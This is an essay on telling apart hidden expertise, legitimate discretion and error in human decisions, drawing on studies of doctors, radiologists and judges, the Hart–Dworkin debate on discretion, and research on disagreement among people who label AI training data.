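A person can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a doctor notices which patients take a drug that makes bleeding worse, a fact missing from the algorithm's data, but weighs the other facts badly. If we compared only their accuracy, the algorithm would look better and we would miss what the doctor noticed.

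*Auditing for Human Expertise* presents a test for this kind of knowledge. The test needs the recorded facts about each case, the expert's prediction and the actual outcome.

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's real predictions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the two predictions, so that each case gets the one the expert made for the other. Count the errors again.
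4. Repeat the third step many times, starting from the real predictions each time.
5. Work out how often the shuffled predictions had as few errors as the real ones. If this almost never happened, the expert probably knew something about the cases that the record lacks.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the record, it shouldn't matter which of two identical-looking patients gets which prediction. In the formal version, with X for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's prediction, the test looks for evidence against

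$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

This means that once X is known, the prediction carries no further information about the outcome.

For most pairs, swapping the doctor's two decisions doesn't change the number of errors. It changes only if the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of them turned out to need the hospital. The swap then creates two errors or removes two.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to emergency departments at three hospitals. Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and heart failure. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or be sent home and readmitted within 30 days.

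The doctors did poorly on simple accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed the hospital, compared with the doctors' 99%. A cut-off of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but sent home over a quarter of the patients who needed the hospital, so accuracy alone is a bad way to choose a rule here.

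The swap test gave a different picture.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | Chance of doing this well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | under 0.1% |

In the first 1,000 pairs, where the nine facts matched exactly, the doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs that counted. No algorithm could do this from those nine facts, because it would have to treat both patients in a pair alike. The doctors may, for example, have considered whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

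The information may still have been somewhere in the hospital's records. A patient's chart contains far more than nine facts, and the score turns exact measurements, such as blood pressure, into a few broad levels. Two patients with the same points could have somewhat different blood pressure, and an algorithm could read the exact figures too. However, the researchers got similar results when they defined the recorded facts differently.

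It also doesn't show that the doctors should have the final say. They may have had useful information in a few cases and admitted far too many patients in the rest. An algorithm that takes the doctor's opinion as one of its inputs might do better than the doctors alone or an algorithm without that opinion.

A more serious concern is that admitting patients could itself affect the outcome. Suppose two patients have the same bleed. The admitted one gets an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome. The other goes home, the bleeding stops, and no bad outcome is recorded. The doctor seems to have told the two apart, but the decision created the difference. Specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on the procedures, which reduces this problem. But the researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't allow for decisions that change outcomes, and I expect some of the 42 pairs arose this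 way.

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. With only 100 pairs, the result for the same doctors in the same hospitals would have narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. When records are detailed, few cases match closely, and pairing cases that differ can make a doctor seem to have unrecorded information when the difference is in the records. Even with plenty of data, a null result could mean that the doctors knew something that didn't affect the measured outcome, such as a patient's wish to be at home. It could also mean that some doctors used the extra information well and others used it badly, as happened with the bail judges.

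### Skill and caution

Decision-makers may differ in skill as well as in preferences, such as how cautious they are. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) tested whether preferences explain the differences between radiologists who looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays at hospitals for US military veterans. The radiologists got similar patients more or less at random, but some diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others.

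Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it, meaning that they sent home more patients who turned out to have it soon afterwards. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more often would have missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Some radiologists must therefore have been worse at reading the images.

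Some radiologists may be more cautious partly because they are less skilled. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense for radiologists who have trouble recognizing it to diagnose it more often. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. This figure depends on their model of how radiologists decide, but the pattern of missed cases can be seen without that model.

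Angelova and colleagues found something similar among bail judges. The people released by more lenient judges did not have higher rates of misconduct. If all the judges had been equally good at predicting misconduct, those rates should have been higher, because the lenient judges would have released riskier people.

These findings suggest that how much hidden context a decision-maker has depends partly on skill. An X-ray is hidden context for an analyst who sees only the diagnosis, but two radiologists can get different amounts of information from the same image. The findings also make uniform rules less attractive. A hospital that told every radiologist to diagnose pneumonia equally often would make the less skilled ones less cautious, and they would probably miss more cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that improving skill would do more good than such a rule.

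### When there is no outcome to check

All of these tests need an outcome that people agree on. Bail is unusually well suited to them, because the law specifies which risks judges should consider and the court records whether they came about. Whether a patient has pneumonia is also a matter of fact, even if it takes a few days to show. Many discretionary decisions have no such outcome. The judges who sentenced the same offenders on paper disagreed about what a sentence was for, so some would have counted a low reoffending rate as success and others would have considered it largely irrelevant.

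Asylum decisions are also hard to evaluate. Successful applicants stay in the United States, so nobody finds out whether they would have been persecuted at home, and courts rarely learn what happened to the people they refused.

An organisation can always pick something it can measure, but this may leave out part of what the decision was for. The manager of the invented shop could check whether customers who got late refunds bought from it again. By that measure, a clerk who gave a refund to a recently widowed customer made a mistake if the customer never returned, though the manager might well have done the same.

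## When is a difference between decision-makers legitimate?

A manager who can't judge a late refund by its results can still ask whether the clerk had the right to grant it and, if a colleague would have refused, whether both answers were acceptable. Legal philosophers have debated such questions for decades, because judges often disagree and courts have to decide which disagreements to tolerate.

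### Why rules leave choices open

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, gave the best-known account in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses are clearly vehicles. A bicycle or an electric toy car shares only some of their features, so the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the ban applies. Hart calls this the *open texture* of rules. Guidelines on interpretation can reduce it but not remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

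Longer rules wouldn't solve the problem either. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they miss. The people who banned cars from the park chose quiet over convenience for drivers. They hadn't decided whether quiet also matters more than the pleasure of children in toy cars, so whoever decides the first toy-car case has to make that choice.

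Discretion differs from hidden context in that more information about the case wouldn't settle the disagreement. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* quotes at length a 1956 lecture in which Hart said that reasonable and honest people may differ in matters of discretion "however well informed of the facts in particular cases". If two clerks disagree only because one of them took the customer's phone call, telling the other about the call should end the disagreement. It won't if they disagree about how generous the shop should be.

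Lawmakers can choose how much to leave open. A precise rule, such as a speed limit, lets people work out for themselves what they must do. A broad standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves more to decide once someone knows the facts, but people may learn only afterwards that they fell short of it. Hart thinks rules work well where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing, or where any answer will do if everyone follows the same one, as with driving on the left. Standards suit questions like what a fair railway fare is. Some fares are plainly too high and others too low to keep the trains running, but many fares in between are reasonable compromises.

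The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write but standards cost more each time someone applies them, so rules cost less overall when similar cases come up often.

Harris County's old bail schedule was close to a pure rule. It would have set the same bail for two assaults with the same charge and criminal history, even if one was much more violent. Hart warned that rigid rules settle future cases in advance but "in the dark".

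### Does a hard case have a right answer?

For Hart, using discretion means reasoning about a choice that has no obviously right answer. Picking a martini over a sherry because you like it better doesn't count, and neither does using a knife to sharpen a pencil, since the knife is obviously the right tool. His main example is a young hostess choosing cutlery for a dinner party. The best silver is beautiful but heavy and blunt, and one guest is an old judge with shaky hands. She has several aims and no rule for ranking them, so she thinks through what could go wrong, asks someone with experience, and decides. She can justify her choice by explaining how she made it, even if the dinner goes badly.

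Henry Hart, a Harvard professor who was in the audience, later suggested a sharper distinction in a letter that Shaw quotes. He wrote that discretion is a choice among options that are all permissible, while a judge deciding a case chooses between two options and regards one of them as right.

Ronald Dworkin's *The Model of Rules* (1967), a critique of H. L. A. Hart's theory of law, distinguishes weak discretion from strong. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion. He must use his judgment, but the order sets the standard and he can get it wrong. If the order is to take any five men, he has strong discretion. People can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but he has obeyed the order whichever five he takes.

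If the invented shop's policy tells clerks to accept late returns "when the customer has a good excuse", and two clerks disagree about the same excuse, Dworkin would say that one of them is mistaken. If the policy instead leaves late returns entirely to the clerk, both may be right.

Dworkin thought that judges have only weak discretion, because principles still bind them when the rules run out. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case that he made famous, a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit under his victim's will, although the statute on wills contained no such exception. The court relied on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) defends the view that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which is the one that best fits and justifies past law. Dworkin thought that two answers would hardly ever be equally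 good in a modern country, because it has so much law. He also argued that an answer can be right even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

Dworkin's theory depends on moral questions having right answers too, because judges must decide which answer justifies the law best. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, says that it requires most questions of value to have one right answer. Hart replied that principles can conflict, just as rules can run out. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, quotes him asking whether several principles might explain a set of rules equally well, which would still leave the judge with a choice.

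The dispute affects how we should read a record of conflicting decisions. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) contrasts preferences with judgments. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong. If one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to think again. If Dworkin is right, a split between judges is nearly always a disagreement in judgment. Hart's hostess fits neither description well. She isn't just following her own taste, but a friend who chose the other knives would not have made a mistake.

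Even if every case has a right answer, judges may reasonably be unsure how to find it. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) considers a judge who knows all the facts and laws but is unsure which theory of judging is correct. Cox argues that following the theory that seems most likely to be right can be a mistake, because theories also differ about how bad an error would be.

Suppose a judge is 70% confident in a theory that narrowly favours refusing a claim, and 30% confident in another on which refusing would be a grave injustice. Wrongly granting the claim does 1 unit of harm by the first theory, and wrongly refusing it does 10 by the second. The expected harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from granting and 0.3 × 10 = 3 from refusing, so the judge should grant the claim, even though the more likely theory favours refusing it. But there may be no common scale for comparing harms between the two theories,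 and Cox doesn't claim to have solved this problem. Two conscientious judges with the same facts and the same favourite theory could therefore still decide differently.

### Permissible without being equal

Dworkin's point about ties depends on the assumption that if neither answer is better, the two must be exactly equal. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang reject that assumption.

A judge deciding where a child will live after a divorce must apply the standard of the child's best interests, which Dajović describes as a mix of factors with no common measure, such as the child's wishes, each parent's health and the family's finances. Suppose the mother lives near the grandparents and the father lives near the child's school, and the judge, after much thought, finds neither home better. Then the father moves into a slightly larger flat on the same street. If the two homes had been exactly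 equal, the extra space would now make his the better one, but it seems odd for that to decide the case.

Write A for the father's old home, A⁺ for his new one and B for the mother's home:

1. A⁺ is better than A.
2. If A and B were equal, A⁺ would be better than B.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
4. So A and B were not equal, although neither was better.

Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls such options *incommensurable*. He thinks that we can't rank them by reason and that either choice is rationally permissible. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), says they are *on a par*, which she regards as a fourth way two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equal.

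Chang argues that we can't say Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or exactly as creative, but we can say he was more creative than a hopeless sculptor. She then imagines that sculptor improving in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one tiny step could turn a sculptor we can compare with Mozart into one we can't, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

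The third step of the argument about the homes is open to doubt. A judge who doesn't know which home is better would also find that a spare room doesn't settle the question. The philosopher John Broome has suggested another explanation, that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is. Neither Raz nor Chang has clearly won this argument, and a judge's sense that a case could go either way doesn't prove that it could.

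A small improvement to one option can still rule out indifference. Doval and colleagues noted that an analyst can explain any pattern of choices by assuming that people were indifferent. Suppose the invented shop starts to charge a small handling fee on late returns, which makes granting them slightly better for the shop. If the clerks care at all about the shop's costs and were indifferent before the fee, they should now grant every request. If they still refuse 40% of requests, indifference was not the explanation. The explanation might be parity, but it might also be fixed habits, noise or something a clerk learned in a phone call.

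### The person who got the other judge

In his lecture *Discretion* (published in 2013), Hart asked which values discretion threatens and which it promotes. The main value it threatens is the principle that officials should treat like cases alike.

Suppose two people from the same town apply for asylum with the same story and the same evidence, but different judges decide their cases. One applicant stays and the government deports the other. The deported applicant can complain that the outcome depended on the judge. This complaint is powerful because it doesn't require either judge to have been wrong. Even if the law permitted both decisions, nothing about the two applicants explains why only one could stay.

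Lotteries normally share out something scarce, such as places at a popular school. Asylum isn't scarce in this way, because the law offers it to everyone who meets the test. This weakens a court's possible defence that it assigned the judges at random, so both applicants had the same chance.

A better reply is that if the law leaves a case open, the person who lost had no right to win. This works only if the law leaves enough cases open to account for the differences between judges. For the New York asylum judges Fischman studied, that would be at least 84% of cases. The reply also doesn't fully answer the complaint, because unequal treatment can need explaining even when nobody was owed anything, as when a parent gives a present to only one of two children.

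Others defend discretion because it lets officials attend to the individual. A magistrate who can consider how badly someone was hurt will often decide better than one who must follow a schedule that leaves this out. But this argument supports different outcomes only when the cases differ. When two magistrates disagree about the same case, their disagreement is a side effect of discretion, and a court should reduce it if it can do so while still letting them consider the details of each case.

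Local values may justify some differences. Dajović argues that standards such as reasonable care draw on a particular community's experience, so two towns might properly apply the same standard differently. That could justify a difference between a fishing village and a city, but hardly one between two judges in the same building. The argument is also weak when a national law guarantees everyone the same protection.

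Differences between decision-makers can also help an institution learn. Hart thought that officials gradually discover which factors matter by seeing how earlier choices turned out. This requires someone to record the reasons for each decision and compare the results. The shop could do this fairly easily with refunds, but asylum courts rarely learn how their decisions turned out.

The last reply is that uniformity can spread a mistake. Suppose six of ten judges would decide a certain kind of case correctly and four would not. If 100 such cases are divided evenly among them, 40 are decided wrongly. If the court makes every judge follow the view of one chosen at random, the expected number of errors is still 40, but the actual number is either zero or 100. Following the majority would remove every error here, but it would make every decision wrong if the majority were mistaken. When the judges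 decide separately, their disagreement at least shows that there is something to look into.

Larger panels are a compromise between leaving judges to their own discretion and giving them all one rule. Kornhauser and Sager argue that, on reasonable assumptions, adding judges to a court should improve its decisions. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. Two single judges would disagree in 42% of cases, and two such panels in about 34%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the panel is right 35% of the time, so panels make decisions worse when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

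These replies justify a good deal of variation when little is at stake or when someone is learning from it, but they are a much weaker justification for treating the applicant in the second room differently.

### Four questions, and where each one fails

An organisation that finds a split in its records could put four questions to each decision. Each catches something, but none is enough.

The first question is whether anyone gave the decision-maker the power to choose. Often a law or policy grants that power openly, which Hart calls *express* discretion. In the toy-car case, nobody meant to leave a choice, but the official had to make one because the rule didn't settle the case. Hart calls this *tacit* discretion. So an official may have a legitimate choice that nobody deliberately granted.

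A decision-maker can have the final say without having discretion. In a game with an official scorer, the recorded score stands even if the scorer wrongly credits a batsman with a run. Hart points out that the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, it would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

The next test is whether the action fell within the permitted range. This rules out extremes, such as a railway fare that would ruin passengers, but it doesn't rule out unacceptable ways of choosing within the range. For example, a clerk who may grant or refuse any late return might refuse customers who look scruffy. Each refusal would pass the test, even though the clerk's way of choosing is unacceptable. People may also disagree about where the range ends, and then they argue about the limit instead of the action.

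Asking for relevant reasons should catch that clerk, unless the clerk lies and logs a plausible reason such as "Five days late, no excuse". Hart admits that judges could decide on a hunch and pick a respectable rule afterwards. He thinks we can often detect this, for example by checking whether people use the same rule to criticise their own conduct and other people's. A manager could check whether the clerk accepted the same lateness from smarter customers.

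The opposite mistake is to distrust everyone who can't give reasons on the spot. A good chess player may follow the rules without thinking about them. The more skilled bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study probably noticed something useful, but it is unclear how well they could have explained it.

The test should be whether the person would decide the same way again unless they could point to something that had changed. The exception matters because people learn. A hostess who chooses different knives after a disastrous dinner is behaving sensibly, even though her decision has changed. Consistency also doesn't make a decision legitimate, since a clerk who always refuses scruffy customers is perfectly consistent.

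When two options are on a par, a decision-maker could choose differently on another day without making a mistake. A clerk who said "it could have gone either way" can later decide the other way without contradiction. But if the clerk said that the customer's illness settled the matter, they need to explain why they refused an identical request a month later. This kind of inconsistency is especially hard to defend when the decision seriously affects someone else, because it reflects neither local values nor a considered view that others could learn from.

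The two asylum judges could pass all four tests. Each may have the power to choose, stay within the law, give honest reasons and decide the same way every time. Even so, the court may still be wrong to let so much depend on which judge a person is assigned. It also needs to ask whether it gains enough from the difference to justify the harm to people who get the stricter judge. A shop can probably tolerate some inconsistency over a pair of shoes, but a court deciding whether to deport someone needs a much better reason for it.

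### What appeal courts check

Appeal courts already apply some of these tests to trial judges' decisions. When the law gives a trial judge discretion, appeal judges usually don't decide the matter afresh. In the United States, they ask whether the judge abused that discretion. English courts take a similar approach. In *G v G* (1985), a custody dispute, the House of Lords held that appeal judges should step in only when a decision falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement.

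Calling a decision discretionary therefore protects it on appeal. In *The Discretion of the Judge*, Bingham describes a judge who, when faced with a difficult problem, would glower at the lawyers and demand to know whether it was a matter for his discretion. Once they agreed that it was, he could relax, because an appeal was unlikely to succeed.

*Gall v. United States* (2007) shows how the review works for federal sentences. Brian Gall had helped to sell ecstasy as a student, then voluntarily left the group and built a law-abiding life. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the trial judge gave him three years' probation. An appeal court overturned the sentence, and the Supreme Court restored it. The Supreme Court held that appeal judges should first check for procedural mistakes, such as miscalculating the guideline range, relying on clearly wrong facts or failing to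 explain the sentence. They should then ask whether the sentence is reasonable overall. They may not overturn it merely because they would have chosen a different one.

This covers power, range and reasons, but not whether the same judge would decide the same way again. It also doesn't make different judges agree. Another judge could have sentenced Gall to 30 months in prison, and that sentence might well have been upheld on appeal too. Federal law requires judges to consider the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants, but only as one factor among several.

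Review also works only if someone writes down the reasons. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) likewise calls for written reasons for the choices people make when they label AI training data.

### Does one choice bind the next?

A person who chooses between two options on a par doesn't normally have to choose the same way next time. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager, children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf. They can choose the film this week and golf the next, and taking turns might even be fairer.

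But a person who ignores their earlier choices can end up worse off. In the example of the two homes, a judge could permissibly move the child from the father's larger flat to the mother's home, since neither is better. If the father then went back to the smaller flat, the judge could permissibly move the child there, since neither of those homes is better either. The child would have moved twice and ended up in a home plainly worse than the first. Each choice looks fine on its own, so the judge has to consider the whole sequence.

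Institutions have stronger reasons than individuals to stick to a choice. As Cox notes, a judge's decision can create a binding precedent, while an ordinary person's moral choice generally doesn't. Once a park authority has let in one toy car, other parents will expect the same, and the authority would need a reason to turn away the next child. In Hart's account, deciding the first case also makes the rule's aim more definite, so the question facing the second official is less open. Keeping to a choice can matter a great deal even when the choice itself may have been arbitrary, as with which side of the road a country drives on.

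How easily an institution can stay consistent depends on how it makes decisions. Kornhauser and Sager argue that a multi-member court will be consistent from case to case if each of its judges is. If the same panel hears the same case again and every judge votes as before, the result will be the same. This argument doesn't apply to a court that assigns each case to a single judge, or to a shop with one clerk at the desk. There, the result can depend on who handles the case even when each person is consistent, as it did with the ten clerks with fixed habits.

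A first choice shouldn't bind forever. Courts sometimes depart from a precedent by finding a relevant difference in the new case, and Hart thinks nobody could list all such differences in advance. The park authority could also decide that toy cars had become a nuisance and announce a ban from next month. It would then treat children who come before and after the ban differently, but it could give them a reason and some warning. If nobody recorded the first decision, the authority can't give a reason or a warning, and the next person at the gate, or an AI agent handling permits, will be choosing from scratch.

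## Can valid disagreement be separated from error in practice?

People who label data for AI systems are easier to study than judges or shop clerks. They might mark whether a comment is offensive, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Several of them often judge the same item, which amounts to a small noise audit. Researchers can also ask them for their reasons, and repeat the question a month later to see whether their answers change. This makes data labeling a good setting in which to try sorting disagreements into mistakes and reasonable differences of opinion.

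### From one right label to several

For decades, researchers in language processing assumed that every item had one correct label, the *gold label*. When labellers disagreed, the researchers usually kept the majority's answer and treated the rest as noise.

That assumption proved doubtful even on tasks that look objective. In *natural language inference*, a labeller reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives an example that 100 people labelled. The first sentence says that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second says that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two people chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. Those who chose neutral may have thought that electronics could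 be an exception, which is hard to call a mistake. The single contradiction label might well be a slip.

In 2022, Plank introduced the term *human label variation* for differences between labels that people choose for valid reasons. It overlaps with discretion, but it also covers different readings of ambiguous texts. Many researchers now use this variation to improve their models. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should also preserve it as an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values. However, Xu and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to reliably separate valid variation from errors such as misclicks, which don't reflect anyone's values.

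### Asking labellers to check their own work

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate valid disagreement from error. Four labellers (master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) worked through 500 sentence pairs in two rounds.

1. Each labeller chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations, after the researchers set aside the "I don't know" answers.
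2. At least a month later, each labeller saw all the explanations for each pair, without names and including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it for that pair now rejected their own explanation.

This is close to asking whether a person would decide the same way again. In one clear error, a labeller chose entailment for a text about Jesuits in Asia, explaining that both sentences suggested the speaker didn't understand, though neither sentence had anything to do with that. In the second round, all four labellers rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

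Before the review, the 500 pairs had 878 different labels between them, or 1.76 per pair. Afterwards 749 were left, or 1.50 per pair. So 129 labels (15%) were errors by this definition, and many pairs still had more than one valid label. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. But 129 faulty labels can't be spread over 188 pairs, so that figure probably includes every pair where someone rejected one of their own explanations.)

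Self-review misses any mistake that the labeller repeats, and a labeller who misunderstood the instructions once will probably misunderstand them again. The labellers were stricter with each other than with themselves. Only 642 labels would have survived if a majority of each labeller's colleagues had decided instead. The gap was widest for "neutral". Of the 153 neutral explanations that either the labeller or the colleagues rejected, the colleagues alone rejected 92. Some of these labellers were probably being stubborn, but others may have had a sound minority reading, and letting colleagues outvote them would bring back the old majority rule.

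The method can also find errors that aren't there. In one pair of sentences, the first said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second that they can cost as much as $5. A labeller called this a contradiction and later took it back, but two of the other three labellers thought the explanation for the label made sense. The first labeller may have spotted a real mistake, been persuaded by a colleague's explanation, or been in a stricter mood.

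A valid label is more likely to be counted as an error when few people chose it. Suppose people wrongly reject 10% of their own good explanations. A valid label with one supporter then has a 10% chance of being counted as an error. With two supporters, the chance falls to 1% if they judge independently, because both would have to reject their own explanations.

The 15% doesn't carry over to ordinary data either, because the sentences came from ChaosNLI, a collection of items on which only three of the original five labellers agreed (Choi, 2026, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*). Choi also tested whether logically tricky words such as "not", "most" and "only" account for the disagreement. These words explained only a few percent of it, and sentences containing them had no detectably higher share of VariErr errors.

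An analyst who has no second round and deletes the labels that few people chose may lose more good labels than bad. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels from least to most popular, only 42 of the first 100 were errors. GPT-4, then a leading model, was also given the explanations and did slightly better, with 46 errors among the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious. Ranking labels by how few other annotators had approved of their explanations put 47 errors in the first 100.

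### Where a reassuring statistic comes from

Chatbot developers rely heavily on a looser kind of label, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Xu and colleagues report that over 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of those cases are pure annotation error. If the second figure is right, labellers' mistakes account for a fairly small share of the disagreement, but the original study didn't measure those mistakes.

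Both figures come from *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024). They studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labellers per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divergent if labellers preferred different answers, unless all of the preferences were slight or tied. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. The "over 30%" therefore holds for the two datasets combined (about 31%) but not for HelpSteer2 alone.

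Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, often assigning several to one pair. The most common was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53.

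In about a fifth of the pairs, the request was unclear. One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other showed the server's command prompt. The user presumably knew which they wanted, but the labellers had to guess. Hidden context caused this disagreement, and asking the user would probably have settled it.

The "fewer than 25%" figure seems to come from a category called "errors", which applied to 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. But these are errors in the chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts. A labeller who overlooked a made-up fact made a mistake, but one who noticed it and still found that answer more useful may not have. An earlier version of *Diverging Preferences* called the category "Genuine Errors", which may have led to the misreading.

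None of the ten categories covers a labeller who was tired or clicked the wrong button. If that happened with the necklace question, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. The bail files in Harris County raised the same problem. Zhang and colleagues show that most divergent pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but not how often that caused the disagreement.

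### One truth or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start with the task instead of the individual label. They ask whether labellers are all trying to find the same right answer, or whether the right answer partly depends on the labeller. They write the truth for labeller $i$ and item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation and $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's stable departure from it. If a task has one shared truth, $\delta_{ij}$ is zero for everyone. Three other things can still affect the label that a person gives. Chew and colleagues illustrate all four with people who mark comments as offensive or not.

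| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Personal interpretation ($\delta_{ij}$) | One labeller always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |
| Ambiguous item ($\beta_j$) | "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and neither labeller can settle on an answer |
| General tendency ($\rho_i$) | Both labellers think sarcasm is offensive, but one usually fails to notice it |
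| Momentary lapse ($\sigma_{ijt}$) | A labeller who doesn't find a comment offensive marks it as offensive once |

Three of these closely resemble the parts of the error equation. A general tendency is much like level noise, a lapse is occasion noise, and personal interpretation is what Kahneman and his colleagues would call stable pattern noise. Chew and colleagues treat personal interpretation as part of the truth, so the same variation can be noise to an insurer and valid disagreement to someone studying offensive language.

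To find out which kind of task they had, they used the second round of VariErr to model the chance that a judge would accept a labeller's explanation. They estimated how much this chance varied between items, judges, labellers and labeller-judge pairs. If there is one shared truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are harder than others. If there are several, labellers and pairs should matter much more than items, because people who see things the same way would accept each other's explanations.

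The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits several truths better than one, but by their own test the result looks mixed. Items mattered far more than labellers or pairings. Judges varied most, which means that some accept explanations more readily than others, but a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on the right answer.

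The figure for pairings is also hard to interpret, because there were only four people and the 16 pairings include the four in which someone judged their own work. If people go easier on their own explanations, the pairing would affect the results even on a task where each case has one correct answer. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that patterns like these don't prove that the differences are valid, since two labellers may agree because they had the same training or use the same bad shortcut.

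The framework may be more useful for planning a new study than for reanalyzing an old one. It shows which data to collect, namely repeated judgments from people who all label the same items, along with some information about those people. Most preference datasets contain much less. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public ones have a single label per example, either because only one person judged it or because the developers merged several judgments.

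AI models now do some of this labelling, which raises the same question about their errors. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model's task to two people who had no part in writing the answer key, and use those people's errors to estimate how ambiguous the task is. If the people and the model are each off by one step on a rating scale for 20% of items, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to ambiguity. But it uses only the error rates, not whether the people and the model made errors on the same items. Ambiguity might explain nearly all of the model's errors if they all fell on the same items as the people's, and very few if none did.

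### Checking choices against principles

Instead of asking labellers what they meant, a researcher can compare their choices with a list of principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, do this for labels meant to make chatbots safer. Drawing on Hart and Dworkin's debate about judges, they define *alignment discretion* as the latitude labellers have in deciding which AI answer is better. How much latitude a labeller has depends on what the principles favour:

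- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours one of the answers, and none favours the other. The labeller has no discretion.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some the other, so the labeller has to decide which matter more.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer, and the labeller can choose freely.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, from the research group PKU-Alignment. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 from the Collective Constitutional AI project, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither clearly did. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs.

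A choice counts as arbitrary if it goes against a consensus among the principles. A labeller's *discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs, excluding those where the labeller had no preference, in which the labeller picked the answer that the principles disfavour. A labeller who tossed a coin would score 50%.

| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
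| People, judging only helpfulness | – | 20.0% |
| People, judging only safety | – | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1% | 48.2% |
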